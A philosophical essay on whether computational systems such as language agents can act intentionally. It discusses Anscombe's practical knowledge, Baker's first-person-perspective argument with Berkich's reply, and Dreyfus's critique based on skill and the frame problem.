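# Whether a Computational System Can Be an Intentional Agent

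## What it means to act intentionally, and what a computational system is

An intentional action is something an agent does for a reason or purpose, as opposed to something that merely happens. A person who raises an arm to greet a friend acts intentionally. If someone else lifts that person's arm while they sleep, the arm still goes up, but the sleeper has not done anything. The philosophy of action studies this difference, usually through examples of healthy adults who flip switches, write letters and go to the barber. People now describe computers in similar terms, saying that a program books a flight or a car brakes for a pedestrian. Philosophers disagree about whether any such system could act intentionally. Some argue that it must lack a kind of knowledge that intentional action requires.

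Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left of my raising my arm once we take away the arm's rising. *Arm Raising and Arm Rising* (1980) observes that the rising is necessary for the raising but not sufficient, so something else seems to be needed. Many philosophers look for it among the causes of the movement. On the theory that Donald Davidson launched in 1963, a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it explain an action by causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* calls this theory possibly the most widely accepted. For example, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that he can get one there.

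In *Intention*, the source of much modern work on the subject, Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) argued that intentional actions are distinguished by the kind of explanation they admit. She thought the search for an ingredient was misguided, because she denied that calling an action intentional refers to any extra feature it has at the time.

### One movement under many descriptions

Her best-known example is a man pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house with drinking water. Someone has poisoned the source and told him so. The people in the house lead a murderous regime, and the poisoner thinks better men will govern once they are dead. As the man pumps, his arm goes up and down, his muscles contract, his arm casts a shadow on a rockery, and the pump clicks out a rhythm. She asks what he is doing.

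He is doing all of these things, but Anscombe treats the phrases as descriptions of one action. To find out which of them describe it as intentional, she asks "Why?", meaning a request for the man's reason for acting. Asked why he is moving his arm, he says he is pumping. Asked why he is pumping, he says it is to fill the house's water supply, and asked why he is doing that, he says it is to poison the people inside. Each answer describes the same movement more broadly and states his intention in doing what he was asked about.

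An action may be intentional under some descriptions and not others. In God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching essay built around extracts from the book, the man replies that he didn't realise he was contracting certain muscles or tapping out a rhythm. He thereby rejects the question, so his action is intentional under the description "pumping water" but unintentional under "tapping out a rhythm". Michael Thompson, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), gives the case of Oedipus, who with a single blow struck a man intentionally and struck his father unintentionally.

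Some answers to "Why?" give a cause rather than a reason for acting. If I knock a cup off the table because I thought I saw a face at the window and jumped, that explains what caused the accident, but I had no reason for knocking the cup. Reasons can concern the past, as causes do, since "he killed my father" is a reason for killing someone. An action can also be intentional without a grand purpose, because a person who answers "for no particular reason" still accepts that the question applies.

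In a harder variation on the pumping case, the man knows about the poison but says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. Anscombe holds that this answer is not the kind that marks an action as intentional, so he pumps intentionally but does not intentionally poison anyone. She then asks whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying what they are. This worry applies with some force to computers, since a chatbot will give a reason for almost anything on request. A sentence of the right form is evidence of a reason for acting only if the speaker was acting on that reason.

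### Two terms with more than one meaning

Philosophers also use "intentional" in a technical sense, in which intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the rain, whether or not the believer acts on it. Hopes, fears and loves also have this property, and a mental state can have it even when its object does not exist, as when a reader admires Sherlock Holmes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the modern idea to Franz Brentano in the late nineteenth century and warns against confusing the term with the ordinary word "intention". An intention is one of many kinds of mental state that are about something, and it has a special role in producing action.

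Sentences and pictures are about things only because people use them that way. John Searle argued in 1980 that the same is true of the symbols in a computer. If he was right, computers may also be unable to act intentionally, because acting for a reason seems to require states that are about the goal and the means to it. Having states that are about things is not enough for intentional action, though, since a forecasting program might have states that really are about tomorrow's weather and still do nothing on purpose.

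"Practical knowledge" is even harder to define. Anscombe uses the term for agents' knowledge of what they are intentionally doing, and she held that this knowledge helps to make the action what it is. She calls it non-observational. The man at the pump can say that he is pumping without watching his arm and inferring it. Similarly, I can know what I am writing on a blackboard without looking, though I have to look to find out what someone else is writing.

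Paul Snowdon notes in *Knowing How and Knowing That* that "practical knowledge" is also used to mean know-how. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that knowing how to do something is distinct from knowing that something is true, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* illustrates the distinction with a swimming lesson. An instructor points to a swimmer and truly tells a pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil believes this and now knows a truth about how to swim, but might still drown if thrown into the pool. Some philosophers reply that know-how is knowledge of a truth, grasped in a distinctively practical way, but they still have to explain what the pupil is missing.

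Acting intentionally also involves knowledge of one's surroundings, that is, of what the present situation contains, allows and calls for. The man at the pump relies on knowing that this handle works the pump and that the pump feeds the house. Aristotle held that a person must have similar knowledge to act voluntarily, including what he is doing, to whom, and why.

A person can have some of these kinds of knowledge without the others. A pupil floundering in the pool knows that she is trying to swim but does not know how. Oedipus knew that he was striking a man and knew how to strike one, but he did not know who the man was, and so did not know that he was striking his father. An argument that computers lack practical knowledge may therefore show that they lack one kind without showing that they lack the others.

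### What counts as a computational system

A computational system is one whose behaviour we can explain as the result of a program operating on its internal states. The program breaks a task into steps small enough for the system to execute and specifies how those steps combine.

In the simplest case, a person writes the program by hand. Don Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, illustrates such a program with a wind-up toy car. A child fits a notched plastic disk over a spindle, and as the disk turns, its notches work a lever that drives the wheels. Each disk sends the car along a different route, which whoever cut the notches decided in advance. A payroll program is far more complicated, but its programmer has likewise decided in advance what it will do.

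A trained neural network acquires its behaviour differently. Programmers write a general procedure for adjusting a very large set of numerical weights, and the training data and feedback determine what the weights become. OpenAI's ChatGPT is built on such a network, which predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a stretch of text. OpenAI then adjusted the network for conversation, partly by reinforcement learning. In this method, the system tries outputs and changes according to a numerical reward, derived in this case from human feedback. Berkich adapts his toy car to illustrate this kind of learning, imagining that it recuts the notches in its own disk according to whether it is getting nearer to its goal. Nobody chose the resulting pattern, but the car still runs on rules. Alan Turing made this point about learning machines in 1950, distinguishing the short-lived rules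 that learning changes from the fixed rules that govern the changes.

A language agent runs a language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, inside a loop. If someone asks the agent to find out why a website is down, the model writes a plan and then a command. The surrounding program runs the command and feeds the output back to the model as more text. The model writes its next command based on that output, and the loop continues until the model reports success or gives up. The model produces only text, but other software executes some of it, so the loop can alter files, send messages and spend money. A record of its steps may look much like the pumping man's answers, with each step there for the sake of a further one.

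Engineers call these systems agents and score them on "agent benchmarks", sets of tasks such as planning a trip or playing a game. In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Hong Yu Wong (2025) doubts that such scores provide any independent evidence of whether the systems are agents. A human would need agency to complete the tasks, and we ordinarily describe them in the language of action, but we can't infer from either fact what is happening when a program completes them.

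### Asking about the action and asking about the agent

Wong separates two questions that philosophers have tended to conflate. The problem of action is whether a given stretch of a system's behaviour is an exercise of its agency or merely something that happens to it. The problem of agenthood is whether the system can act at all. Wong treats the problem of agenthood as prior, because if a system cannot act, none of its behaviour is action. Philosophers could neglect this problem while they wrote about healthy adults, whose agency nobody doubted, but it has to come first when the subject is infants, animals or machines.

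The difference matters because people can easily mistake a distinction within a machine's behaviour for proof of agency. An artificial system may produce one output because of what it has learned and another because of a circuit glitch, and we may want to say that the system "did" only the first. Wong points out that this contrast does not show that the system is active in any substantial sense. One could draw a similar contrast for a washing machine. The question of agency does not take absolute priority, though, since nobody can judge whether a system is an agent without some idea of which parts of its behaviour might be actions.

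One way to judge whether a system is an intentional agent, which Wong calls architectural, is to start from undisputed agents, work out what inner organisation makes them agents, and look for it in other systems. This can become chauvinistic if we treat every human feature as a requirement for agency. A behavioural approach is to look at what the system does and ask whether we can make sense of it only by attributing beliefs and desires to it. The danger is credulity, since Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed in 1944 that people readily see agency in moving geometric shapes. Wong concludes that neither approach is enough by itself, which seems right. If so, neither fluent behaviour nor an unfamiliar design can settle the question on its own.

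Sceptics about machine agency usually argue in the architectural way, from something that agents must have. Berkich gives the general form:

1. If something is an original agent, it must have property P.
2. No machine can have property P.
3. So no machine can be an original agent.

A sceptic who denies that a computational system can have original agency, or agency of its own, can still accept that it has derived agency. A system has derived agency only through the purposes of its makers or users. For example, the sceptic can agree that a Mars rover drives round a rock, as long as we add that its driving extends the agency of the engineers who built it.

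The argument is valid, so its strength depends on which property P is. Berkich observes that the argument is stronger the more clearly agency requires P and mechanism excludes it. A sophisticated P is easier to deny to machines, but harder to require of every agent, including a small child or a dog. The premise that machines cannot have P is also a strong claim. The failures of present systems could not prove it, and a single machine with P would refute it.

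Berkich examines an argument by Lynne Rudder Baker in which P is the ability to form intentions. Three other candidates for P bear more directly on what an agent knows and can do. The first, and the closest to Anscombe, is knowledge of one's own action. The sceptic says that a computer may log what it does but does not know what it is doing in the way that the man at the pump does. The second is skill in one's surroundings, the capacity to see what a situation requires and respond well, which some sceptics think no set of rules and facts can supply. The third is the capacity to fail and to learn from it. A person who presses the wrong key has failed by her own standards and can correct herself, whereas on the sceptic's view a computer's errors are errors only to the people who wanted it to do something else.

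## The case that computers lack an agent's knowledge of their own actions

A man sitting with his legs crossed can usually say that they are crossed without looking. Anscombe introduced the idea of knowledge without observation through cases like this one, which Teichman (2022), in *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'*, traces to Wittgenstein's late writings. The man does not work out the position of his legs from a sensation, such as a tingle in one knee. Anscombe called this knowledge because he could be wrong and someone looking at him could tell him so. She did not think that people know where they feel pain, because someone who sincerely says where it hurts cannot be mistaken in that way.

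She then applied the idea to action. A person who is doing something intentionally knows, without watching herself, that she is doing it. If she has to see her foot move to realise that she is tapping it, she has not been tapping it on purpose. This is why a person can reject the question "Why?" by saying "I was not aware I was doing that".

The claim is stronger than the example of the legs suggests, because much of what people do intentionally happens outside their bodies. On Anscombe's view, someone who is intentionally painting a wall yellow knows that he is painting it yellow, which is a fact about the wall as well as about his arm.

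### The cause of what it understands

Most knowledge depends on the facts known. In *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, Campbell gives the example that she knows the pangolin is endangered partly because it is. Anscombe calls this kind of knowledge speculative and contrasts it with practical knowledge, which she describes, in a phrase from Thomas Aquinas, as "the cause of what it understands". When Campbell intentionally drinks her coffee, the fact that she is doing so intentionally depends on her knowing it. If she drank it unawares, she would still be drinking it, but not intentionally.

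An example from Schwenkler's *Understanding “Practical Knowledge”* helps explain the word "cause" here. A woman called Vashti is moving her hand, cracking an egg, making a soufflé and preparing her daughter's breakfast. A physical description of the hand and the egg would leave out that she is doing each of these things in order to do the next. Her understanding of what she is doing supplies that order, and so makes the movements one action. Philosophers in Aristotle's tradition would call her understanding a formal cause. An efficient cause, by contrast, brings something about as the blow of an axe brings down a tree. Schwenkler adds that Vashti's knowledge must also guide her as she works, so that she does what she means to do.

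Teichman thinks the important sense of "cause" is the efficient one, so that when I deliberately eat beef, my knowing that I am eating it brings it about that I do. The disagreement with Schwenkler matters for machines because, if practical knowledge were simply a representation that brings about what it represents, a stored instruction that makes a motor turn would come close to being practical knowledge. On Schwenkler's account, the system would also have to understand the turning of the motor as a step towards some end.

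### The shopper's list and the detective's list

Anscombe illustrates the difference between practical and speculative thought with a man shopping from a list. A detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. When they have finished, the two lists may match word for word.

Suppose, though, that the shopper's list has butter on it and his basket contains margarine. He should swap the margarine for butter. He cannot fix his mistake by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list, because he would still not have what he set out to buy. If the detective is the one who has written "butter", he should correct his list. If he secretly swapped the margarine for butter, his list would match the basket, but it would still be a false record of what the shopper had chosen.

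The corrections differ because the shopper uses his list to decide what to put in the basket, whereas the detective uses his to record what is there. The shopper can rewrite his list if he decides he would rather have margarine, but then he is changing his mind rather than correcting an error.

Anscombe, borrowing an expression from Theophrastus, calls an error like the shopper's a mistake in performance, meaning that the error lies in what someone did rather than in what she believed. Her other example is a man who says to himself "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B. What he said was false, but his mistake was pressing the wrong button. *Slips, Thoughts and Actions* (Felix 2015) similarly defines slips as errors in performance in which an agent violates her own governing intention.

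A mistake in performance can come with a false belief. In Campbell's example, I think I am drinking my coffee but have picked up your cup. When you tell me, I revise my opinion about whose coffee it is, but I also put your cup down and pick up mine. I had a false belief about the cup, but my drinking was a mistake because I meant to drink my own coffee.

Campbell explains this by proposing that practical knowledge involves an intention, just as speculative knowledge involves a belief. This is a radical proposal because most philosophers assume that a person who knows something must believe it. It would explain why nobody asks an agent for evidence that she is doing what she says. Evidence helps people make their beliefs fit the facts, but someone who intends to drink her coffee has to make her behaviour fit her intention. If Campbell is right, a computer without intentions could not have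 practical knowledge, however much it recorded about itself.

Many philosophers describe the contrast between the lists as one of "direction of fit", meaning that some mental states should fit the world while the world should fit others. Frost (2012) calls direction of fit a hopeless idea, arguing that it makes practical and theoretical thought look more symmetrical than they are. This warning is useful when considering computers, because a system might change the world to fit something it has stored and still lack much of what a shopper has.

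### How far the knowledge reaches

The man who presses Button B does not know that he is pressing Button A, because he isn't pressing it. Some philosophers have concluded that an agent's special knowledge must be of something less vulnerable to accident. H. P. Grice and Sarah Paul limit it to the agent's intention, and Brian O'Shaughnessy limits it to her trying. Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, argues that Anscombe rejected any such limits. Opening a window means making certain movements with a certain result. So a person who knows that she is opening the window must know that this is happening, which an onlooker could know by observation.

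Özaltun relies on section 45 of *Intention*, where Anscombe imagines a man directing the construction of a building purely by giving orders. He cannot see the site and gets no reports, so he needs a superhuman imagination to work out what comes next. Anscombe says he knows what the house is like. An objector might reply that he knows only that the house is like this if the workers have obeyed him. She answers with a simpler case, in which she writes "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut. She does not need to add "if my intention is getting executed" when she says what she is writing.

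But if something went wrong with the chalk, no words would appear. The text then says that her knowledge would have been the same even so, and interpreters disagree about whose view this is. Teichman takes it to be Anscombe's own. He thinks that the writer still knows, in an unusual sense of "know", what she was writing, and that only her execution is open to correction. Özaltun attributes the remark to an imagined objector. On this reading, the writer did not know that she was writing those words, since nobody can know what is not so, but this was because she failed to write them, not because she misjudged the evidence.

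Özaltun describes someone who says "I will visit a friend" and then gets lost on the way. His statement turns out to be false, but looking back, he would wish that he had made sure of the route, not that he had said something else.

This reading has the advantage of keeping the ordinary meaning of "know", but it makes practical knowledge harder to have. Schwenkler points out that God's knowledge could create its object from nothing, whereas human beings have to reshape existing material. He concludes that an agent's knowledge of her action can rest on perception and still be practical, because it helps to produce the action. Philosophers also dispute whether people always have such knowledge when they act intentionally. Davidson opened this dispute in 1974 by arguing that someone can act intentionally without believing that she is succeeding.

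On Özaltun's account, practical knowledge extends beyond one's own intentions, so a computer would have to bring about what it intended, as well as have intentions and a way of knowing them. Özaltun accepts that agents depend on bodies and perception but does not think these make them agents. For example, a man who directs the construction of a building is its builder because he decides, at each step, what to do next.

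### A record and a plan

Anscombe was writing about people. A sceptic about machines can add a premise about computers and argue as follows:

1. Anyone who does something intentionally has practical knowledge of doing it.
2. Practical knowledge does not come from observing what happens. It sets a standard that what happens has to meet.
3. The only knowledge a computer has of what it does is a record that it compiles from the results.
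4. So no computer does anything intentionally.

The sceptic adds the claim about computers to Anscombe's claims about intentional action and practical knowledge, and most of the argument's difficulties lie in that added claim.

The case has some plausibility. Suppose a language agent reports that it has restarted a web server. The model based its report on the output of the restart command. If the output had contained an error message, the report ought to have been different, just as the detective ought to correct his list to match the basket. An engineer can read the same output, and if it conflicts with the agent's report, she will believe the output. Teichman holds that people who know without observation what they are doing have a unique authority to say what it is, even though others can point out that they have botched it. The agent's report seems to have no such authority.

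However, the agent also wrote a plan. If the plan is to get the server running and the output shows that it is still down, the agent usually keeps that step and tries another command. Similarly, when a room is too cold, a thermostat turns on the heating and leaves the setting alone. Both machines change the world to match something they have stored, as the shopper does. So the sceptic cannot say that everything in a computer resembles the detective's list.

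The sceptic has to say instead that the stored plan is not the computer's own knowledge of what it is doing. This is easy to accept for the thermostat, whose setting is a standard for the room but hardly something the thermostat knows. The way a system corrects a mismatch also doesn't show whose purposes it serves. A shopper who buys margarine when butter is on the list has made a mistake, even if the list belongs to a neighbour. A machine that corrects its behaviour to match a plan might therefore have only derived agency.

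Özaltun's account of the builder suggests a way to decide the matter. A programmer who writes a payroll program settles every step in advance, so the programmer seems to be in the builder's position and the computer merely carries out orders. This is harder to say about a language agent. When a user asks it to get a website working, the plan the model writes determines which command comes next, and neither the user nor the programmer settled that. The sceptic can still reply that the plan is only more text, and that its steps are means to an end only for the people who read it. To defend this reply, the sceptic needs a reason to think computers cannot have intentions. Experiments on whether models know anything about their own outputs would not be enough, since a system could know a great deal about its outputs without intending any of them.

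### Baker's argument from the first-person perspective

In *Why Computers Can't Act*, Baker (1981) argues that machines are not agents because they lack an irreducible first-person perspective. She holds that an agent must be able to form intentions, and that forming them requires such a perspective.

Baker treats the link between agency and intention as a matter of definition. Someone can intend to get to a lecture on time without saying so to herself, but she must be able to have the thought. Baker adopts the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda's view that to intend something is to be disposed to think, with endorsement, "I shall do A". Such a thought differs from a prediction about oneself because it tends to bring the action about.

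Hauser challenges this starting point. A robot that raises its arm differs from one whose arm someone else lifts, and much the same difference holds for people. Hauser concludes that either robots have intentions or something other than intention distinguishes acts from mere movements. But one could draw the same contrast for a washing machine, so the contrast does not show that the robot acts, and Baker can keep her definition.

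She explains the first-person perspective with a story about J. Johnson, a New York multimillionaire. Kidnappers hit him on the head and leave him by a road in Vermont, where he wakes up with no memory of his recent life. He reads about the missing millionaire in the newspaper and comes to believe that J. Johnson is wealthy, but not that he himself is wealthy. Then he wins the Vermont lottery and reads that J. Johnson's financial empire has collapsed, so he believes that he is wealthy and that J. Johnson is a pauper. All these beliefs are about the same man, but no name or description captures what he believes when he thinks "I am wealthy".

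Intentions involve this kind of thought too. When Jones intends to go home, he must think of the person going home as himself, not merely as a man who happens to be Jones. If J. Johnson read that J. Johnson had to appear in court on Monday, he would not set off for the courthouse unless he realized that the notice was about him. Baker extends the point to intentions that seem to concern other people. If Jake intends Dan to go home, then Jake intends that he himself do something to bring this about, such as telling Dan to leave.

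Baker grants, for the sake of argument, that computers have thoughts in the weak sense of having internal states with content. A computer can also print "I am in state S", and the sentence will refer to the computer, just as the words "Don't drink me" on a bottle of poison refer to the bottle. She gives two main reasons for thinking that computers cannot refer to themselves in any stronger sense.

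A program transforms information according to rules, and Baker holds that no rules lead from third-person facts to a first-person perspective. Oedipus knew that someone had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he did not conclude that he had killed Laius. He could discover the truth only because he already had some first-person beliefs to reason from.

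This shows at most that nobody can reason from third-person facts alone to a first-person perspective. People do not get theirs that way either, so a computer's inability to do so would not set it apart from them. Baker needs to show that no rule-based mechanism could give a system a first-person perspective, and the story of Oedipus is not evidence for that.

Baker's other reason is that a computer can misuse "I" in a way that a self-conscious speaker cannot. If Smith says "I have heartburn", she may be wrong that it is heartburn, since it could be a mild heart attack, but she cannot be wrong about who has it. Baker then describes a computer, Q, that answers questions about itself and another computer, R. Q tells them apart correctly when it uses their names, but when a question calls for the word "I", it answers as if it were R. Q must therefore be using "I" as just another name.

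The example shows that a computer could misuse "I", but not that every computer could. Suppose a warehouse robot receives a message that unit 7 has a low battery. The robot is unit 7, but it has no record of its number, so it keeps working. An hour later its battery sensor gives a low reading, and the robot goes to the charger. The sensor uses no name, and it cannot pick out the wrong robot because it monitors only the battery inside the robot's own casing. The robot's two responses differ in much the same way as Johnson's responses to news about "J. Johnson" and to news about himself.

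Baker would reply that engineers can describe everything in the robot without first-person language. She compares a computer that scans itself to a self-defrosting refrigerator, for which there is no difference between defrosting itself and defrosting a refrigerator that is in fact itself. The robot's behaviour, however, does differ in this way. The example does not show that the robot is conscious of itself, but it suggests that some of what Baker describes does not require self-consciousness.

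### Berkich's reply and Baker's revision

Berkich denies that forming an intention requires self-consciousness. He relies on Davidson's account, on which a person does A with the intention of doing B if she favours doing B, believes that by doing A she will do B, and acts because of these attitudes. The account does not include the thought "I shall do A". Baker could object that the belief must still be about the agent herself. Berkich answers that it can be about her without her thinking of herself as "I". He says that this requires at most self-representation, which a system could have without being self-conscious.

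He also imagines a caveman called Thog who meets a sabre-toothed tiger. If Thog had to endorse the thought "I shall climb a tree to avoid the tiger" before he started climbing, he would lose time and very likely be killed. This counts against the view that an intention requires conscious rehearsal. It is less effective against Baker, who described intending as a disposition that people need not put into words. It does not affect Anscombe's view, because Thog can know what he is doing while he climbs without having told himself beforehand.

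Another problem is that a belief that merely happens to be about oneself may not lead to action. If Thog saw a man and a tiger reflected in a pool and did not recognise the man as himself, he might believe that the man would be safe in a tree and still stay where he was. Berkich makes a better suggestion, that ordinary intentions leave the self out. An agent believes that doing A will bring about B, and therefore does A. Thog needs only to believe that climbing the tree is a way to escape the tiger. He does not have to work out who should climb it, since his beliefs move only his own limbs.

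Berkich also thinks that Baker's idea of programming was too narrow. She assumed that a machine has only the information its programmer supplies, but machines can gather information through sensors, learn by trial and error, and run programs written by other programs. Mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, but the rovers mapped the ground and planned routes around obstacles. Berkich calls this intention-formation of the crudest sort. He admits that someone would still have to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires. Without that, the rovers are evidence only that a machine can find the means to a goal that people have given it.

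Baker later moved in this direction. Berkich reports that in work published between 1998 and 2013 she came to distinguish a rudimentary first-person perspective from a robust one. A dog that wants a bone digs where it remembers burying it. The dog reasons from its own position at the centre of its world, but it has no concept of itself. Baker thought this rudimentary perspective was enough for minimal agency, which she also attributed to infants. Only persons have a robust perspective, which allows them to think of themselves as themselves. The revision was partial, since in 1981 she had already allowed that dogs do things intentionally in one sense, while denying that they are full-fledged agents.

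Given Baker's distinction, a sceptic who denies that a robot does anything intentionally would have to show that it lacks even a dog's point of view, not just that it cannot think "I shall do A". The sceptic may be able to show this, because a dog wants its bone and it is not obvious that a rover wants anything. Pointing out that people make robots for their own purposes would not be enough, since Baker argued in 2008 that this does not make artifacts inferior to natural objects.

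Baker's remaining argument concerns actions that require an agent to think of itself as itself. Promising is a plausible example, since a person who makes a promise must understand that she is the one who has to keep it. But to show that no computer could make a promise, Baker would still need her claim that no program could produce a robust perspective, and her reasons for that claim were weak. Berkich points out that children normally pass from minimal to moral agency as they grow up, and that Baker does not explain precisely how. Without an explanation, it is hard to say whether a machine could do the same.

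## The case that agency depends on skill in dealing with one's surroundings

The man at the pump has to be able to do what he knows he is doing. If the handle is stiff, he leans on it harder, and if it comes off in his hand, he stops pumping and looks for the bolt. One explanation for this ability is that he has stored many facts about pumps and rules for using them. Many early AI researchers assumed that people work in roughly this way and tried to build machines that did the same. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that these researchers had misunderstood what people do.

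Put in terms of agency, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent must be able to respond to what matters in its situation.
2. No stock of facts and rules is enough to produce this responsiveness.
3. A computer has only facts and rules to go on.
4. So a computer cannot be an agent.

Dreyfus wrote more about intelligence than about agency. But in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*, Gehrman and Schwenkler treat his account of skill as a rival to the causal theory of action, because he denies that a skilled agent needs a mental representation of her goal.

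### How a learner becomes an expert driver

Dreyfus (2002) argues in *Intelligence without representation* that skill is not a matter of following rules, using the example of an adult learning to drive. The instructor starts the novice on things that anyone can recognise without experience, such as the speedometer reading, and gives him rules about them, such as shifting into second gear at ten miles an hour. Dreyfus compares the novice to a computer following a program. He notes in *A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition* that the gear rule works badly because the car will stall if the driver shifts too soon on a hill or with a heavy load.

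An advanced beginner driver has learned from examples to hear when the engine is racing and when it is straining, since no list of features captures these sounds. His instructor can now tell him to shift up when the engine races. Dreyfus calls this instruction a maxim rather than a rule, because it is useful only to someone who already has some understanding of driving.

With more experience, the learner notices more than he can handle. A competent driver copes by choosing a plan, which determines what he attends to and what he ignores. Leaving the freeway on a curve, he considers his speed, the road surface and how much of a hurry he is in, and may conclude that he is going too fast. Nobody could have given him a list of all such situations, so he has to choose without being sure he is right. He is relieved if he gets round the curve and shaken if he starts to skid. Dreyfus thinks that a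 learner who avoids this emotional involvement will stop improving, because feeling his successes and failures strengthens good responses and weakens bad ones.

A proficient driver approaching a curve in the rain feels at once that he is going too fast, but he still has to decide whether to brake or ease off the accelerator. An expert takes his foot off the accelerator and presses the brake by the right amount without having to decide.

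According to Dreyfus, an expert has learned to tell apart a vast number of situations and respond to each, not simply to follow the novice's rules unconsciously. By one estimate, a chess master can distinguish about 50,000 types of position, and Dreyfus suggests that driving involves a similar number.

Dreyfus's evidence is mostly a description of what learning is like for the learner. It gives good reason to think that experts are not aware of applying rules, but their brains might still apply rules unconsciously. Dreyfus replies that nobody has evidence for such rules, and that people believe in them only because they assume that all orderly behaviour must follow rules. This is a fair challenge to someone who insists that the rules exist, but it doesn't show that there are none.

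### Getting a grip on things

Dreyfus takes two ideas from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty to explain how skill works without rules. One is the "intentional arc", a loop between a person and her surroundings in which experience changes how things look to her and what they prompt her to do, and the results of her response refine her skill. For example, someone who has spilled coffee before sees a mug full to the brim as something to lift slowly, without having to remember the earlier spills and draw a conclusion from them.

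When a person lifts a mug and the coffee tilts towards the rim, she levels her hand. She senses that something is slightly off and moves to improve it, without aiming at an angle she has in mind. She probably could not say what the right angle is. Merleau-Ponty calls this a tendency towards "maximal grip". It also leads people to step back from a large painting until they can see both the whole and its details.

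In the children's game of "hot and cold", the searcher does not need to know where the hidden object is, but the person giving the clues does. It seems that something in the woman with the mug must likewise represent the right position, or she could not sense that she was getting closer to it. Dreyfus answers this puzzle with a model of the brain by the neuroscientist Walter Freeman. In this model, learning shapes a landscape of possible brain states, and what a person perceives puts her brain on a slope in that landscape. Her movements then carry it downhill, as a river reaches the lowest ground without representing where that is.

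Freeman's model was about learning, and Dreyfus only supposes that it extends to action. He also says that it suits basic skills, such as getting around, better than holding a conversation. He accepts that something similar happens in computer simulations of reinforcement learning. The simulated learner starts with a goal and feedback on its successes and failures. It gradually develops the equivalent of a sense of how it is doing at each moment, without needing to represent the goal. If this is right, acting without a represented goal does not distinguish people from computers.

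### Whether absorbed experts act intentionally

If the situation draws a driver's foot to the brake, he may not seem to be acting at all. Gehrman and Schwenkler say that Dreyfus's experts can sound like iron filings near a magnet, in which case Anscombe's question "Why?" would not apply to them. Dreyfus answers that the expert stays in control because he could stop if he wanted to.

Gehrman and Schwenkler give another answer on his behalf. On Monday, a well-rested driver goes to work with her phone in her bag. She changes gear smoothly and judges the yellow lights well. On Tuesday, she drives the same route while arguing with her spouse by voice message, grinds the gears, and parks at work before remembering that she has an appointment across town. Both drives are automatic in a sense, but she is absorbed in driving on Monday and in the argument on Tuesday. So on Tuesday the argument may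 be skilled intentional action while the driving is not. This seems too strict about the driving, since a person can do something intentionally but badly. But the example does show that an absorbed driver need not be an automaton.

Dreyfus's view conflicts with the argument that computers can't act because they lack practical knowledge. He liked to quote the basketball player Larry Bird, who said that he had often passed the ball and not realised it until a moment later. Dreyfus concluded that an expert can do what the situation demands without knowing, in Anscombe's non-observational way, that she is doing it. If he is right, a computer's lack of such knowledge would not show that it cannot act. A sceptic about machines can't combine the two arguments, because Dreyfus denies a premise of the other.

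### The problem of relevance

The most influential part of Dreyfus's case concerns what philosophers now call the frame problem. Wheeler (2008) defines it in *Cognition in Context* as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" can think and act in ways that are sensitive to what is relevant in context.

Dreyfus develops the problem through an example about betting on horses, which the philosopher Charles Taylor extended. A program could store each horse's age, past results and jockey, and Dreyfus allows that it might then do better than an average bettor. But suppose one jockey's mother died yesterday. Even if the program had stored this fact, along with the general fact that people often perform badly after a bereavement, it would still have to connect them with the race. Whoever stored the general fact would not have labelled it "horse racing", since it could bear on many other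 things.

The program could look up everything it has stored about the jockey. It would then find that his mother has died, but also that his second cousin has been elected dogcatcher in another city. It could test each fact for relevance to the race, but if it tests them all it will never finish. If it skips some to save time, it may miss one that matters.

Adding rules about which facts matter in which situations does not solve the problem, as Cappuccio and Wheeler explain in *Ground-Level Intelligence*, because the system then has to work out which of those rules apply to the present situation. If it needs further rules to do that, it has to choose among those as well, and so on without end.

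They also distinguish two problems a system might face. A bettor has to pick out what matters to the bet, but he also has to notice when to stop thinking about it, for example because the grandstand is on fire. Some patients with a neurological disorder called utilization behaviour seem to lose the second ability. Such a patient may see an unmade bed in someone else's house and start making it. She responds properly to the bed but not to the fact that it isn't hers. The philosopher Erik Rietveld takes such cases to show that the two abilities normally work together.

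### Why Dreyfus turned to needs and the body

A human bettor would often see the point of the obituary as soon as he read it. Dreyfus, following Taylor, attributes this to the bettor's desire to pick a winner. In their view, having that desire already means seeing the race as something that could go wrong, so signs of trouble stand out without his first having to collect neutral facts and work out which ones bear on his purpose.

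Dreyfus thinks it would not help to give the computer purposes of its own in the form of a list of goals ranked by importance. The list would be one more set of facts that the program would have to consult at intervals and work out how to apply to the case at hand. He adds that human needs do not form such a list. A man who falls in love did not need that particular woman before he met her, although afterwards it seems to him that he had been lacking her all along. His need became definite only when he found what satisfied it, and many other things then came to matter to him in a new way.

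The body matters to this argument because Dreyfus traces people's concerns, directly or indirectly, to bodily needs. Having a body also spares people a great deal of calculation. An itch on the head and an itch on the back may be close together in space, but reaching them takes very different movements. People make these movements without working out the geometry, whereas the programmers of early robot arms had to calculate them.

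The regress is a serious problem for any system that needs a rule before it can apply a rule. But people evidently avoid it, through some mechanism in their brains. Something in the bettor's brain makes the obituary stand out, and calling this "concern" describes the result without explaining it. In an early rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the AI researcher Seymour Papert complained more harshly that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none could exist. This is unfair to the regress argument, which gives a reason why one kind of program should fail, but it is a better objection to the claim that a computer can be programmed in no other way.

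### What changes when a network learns

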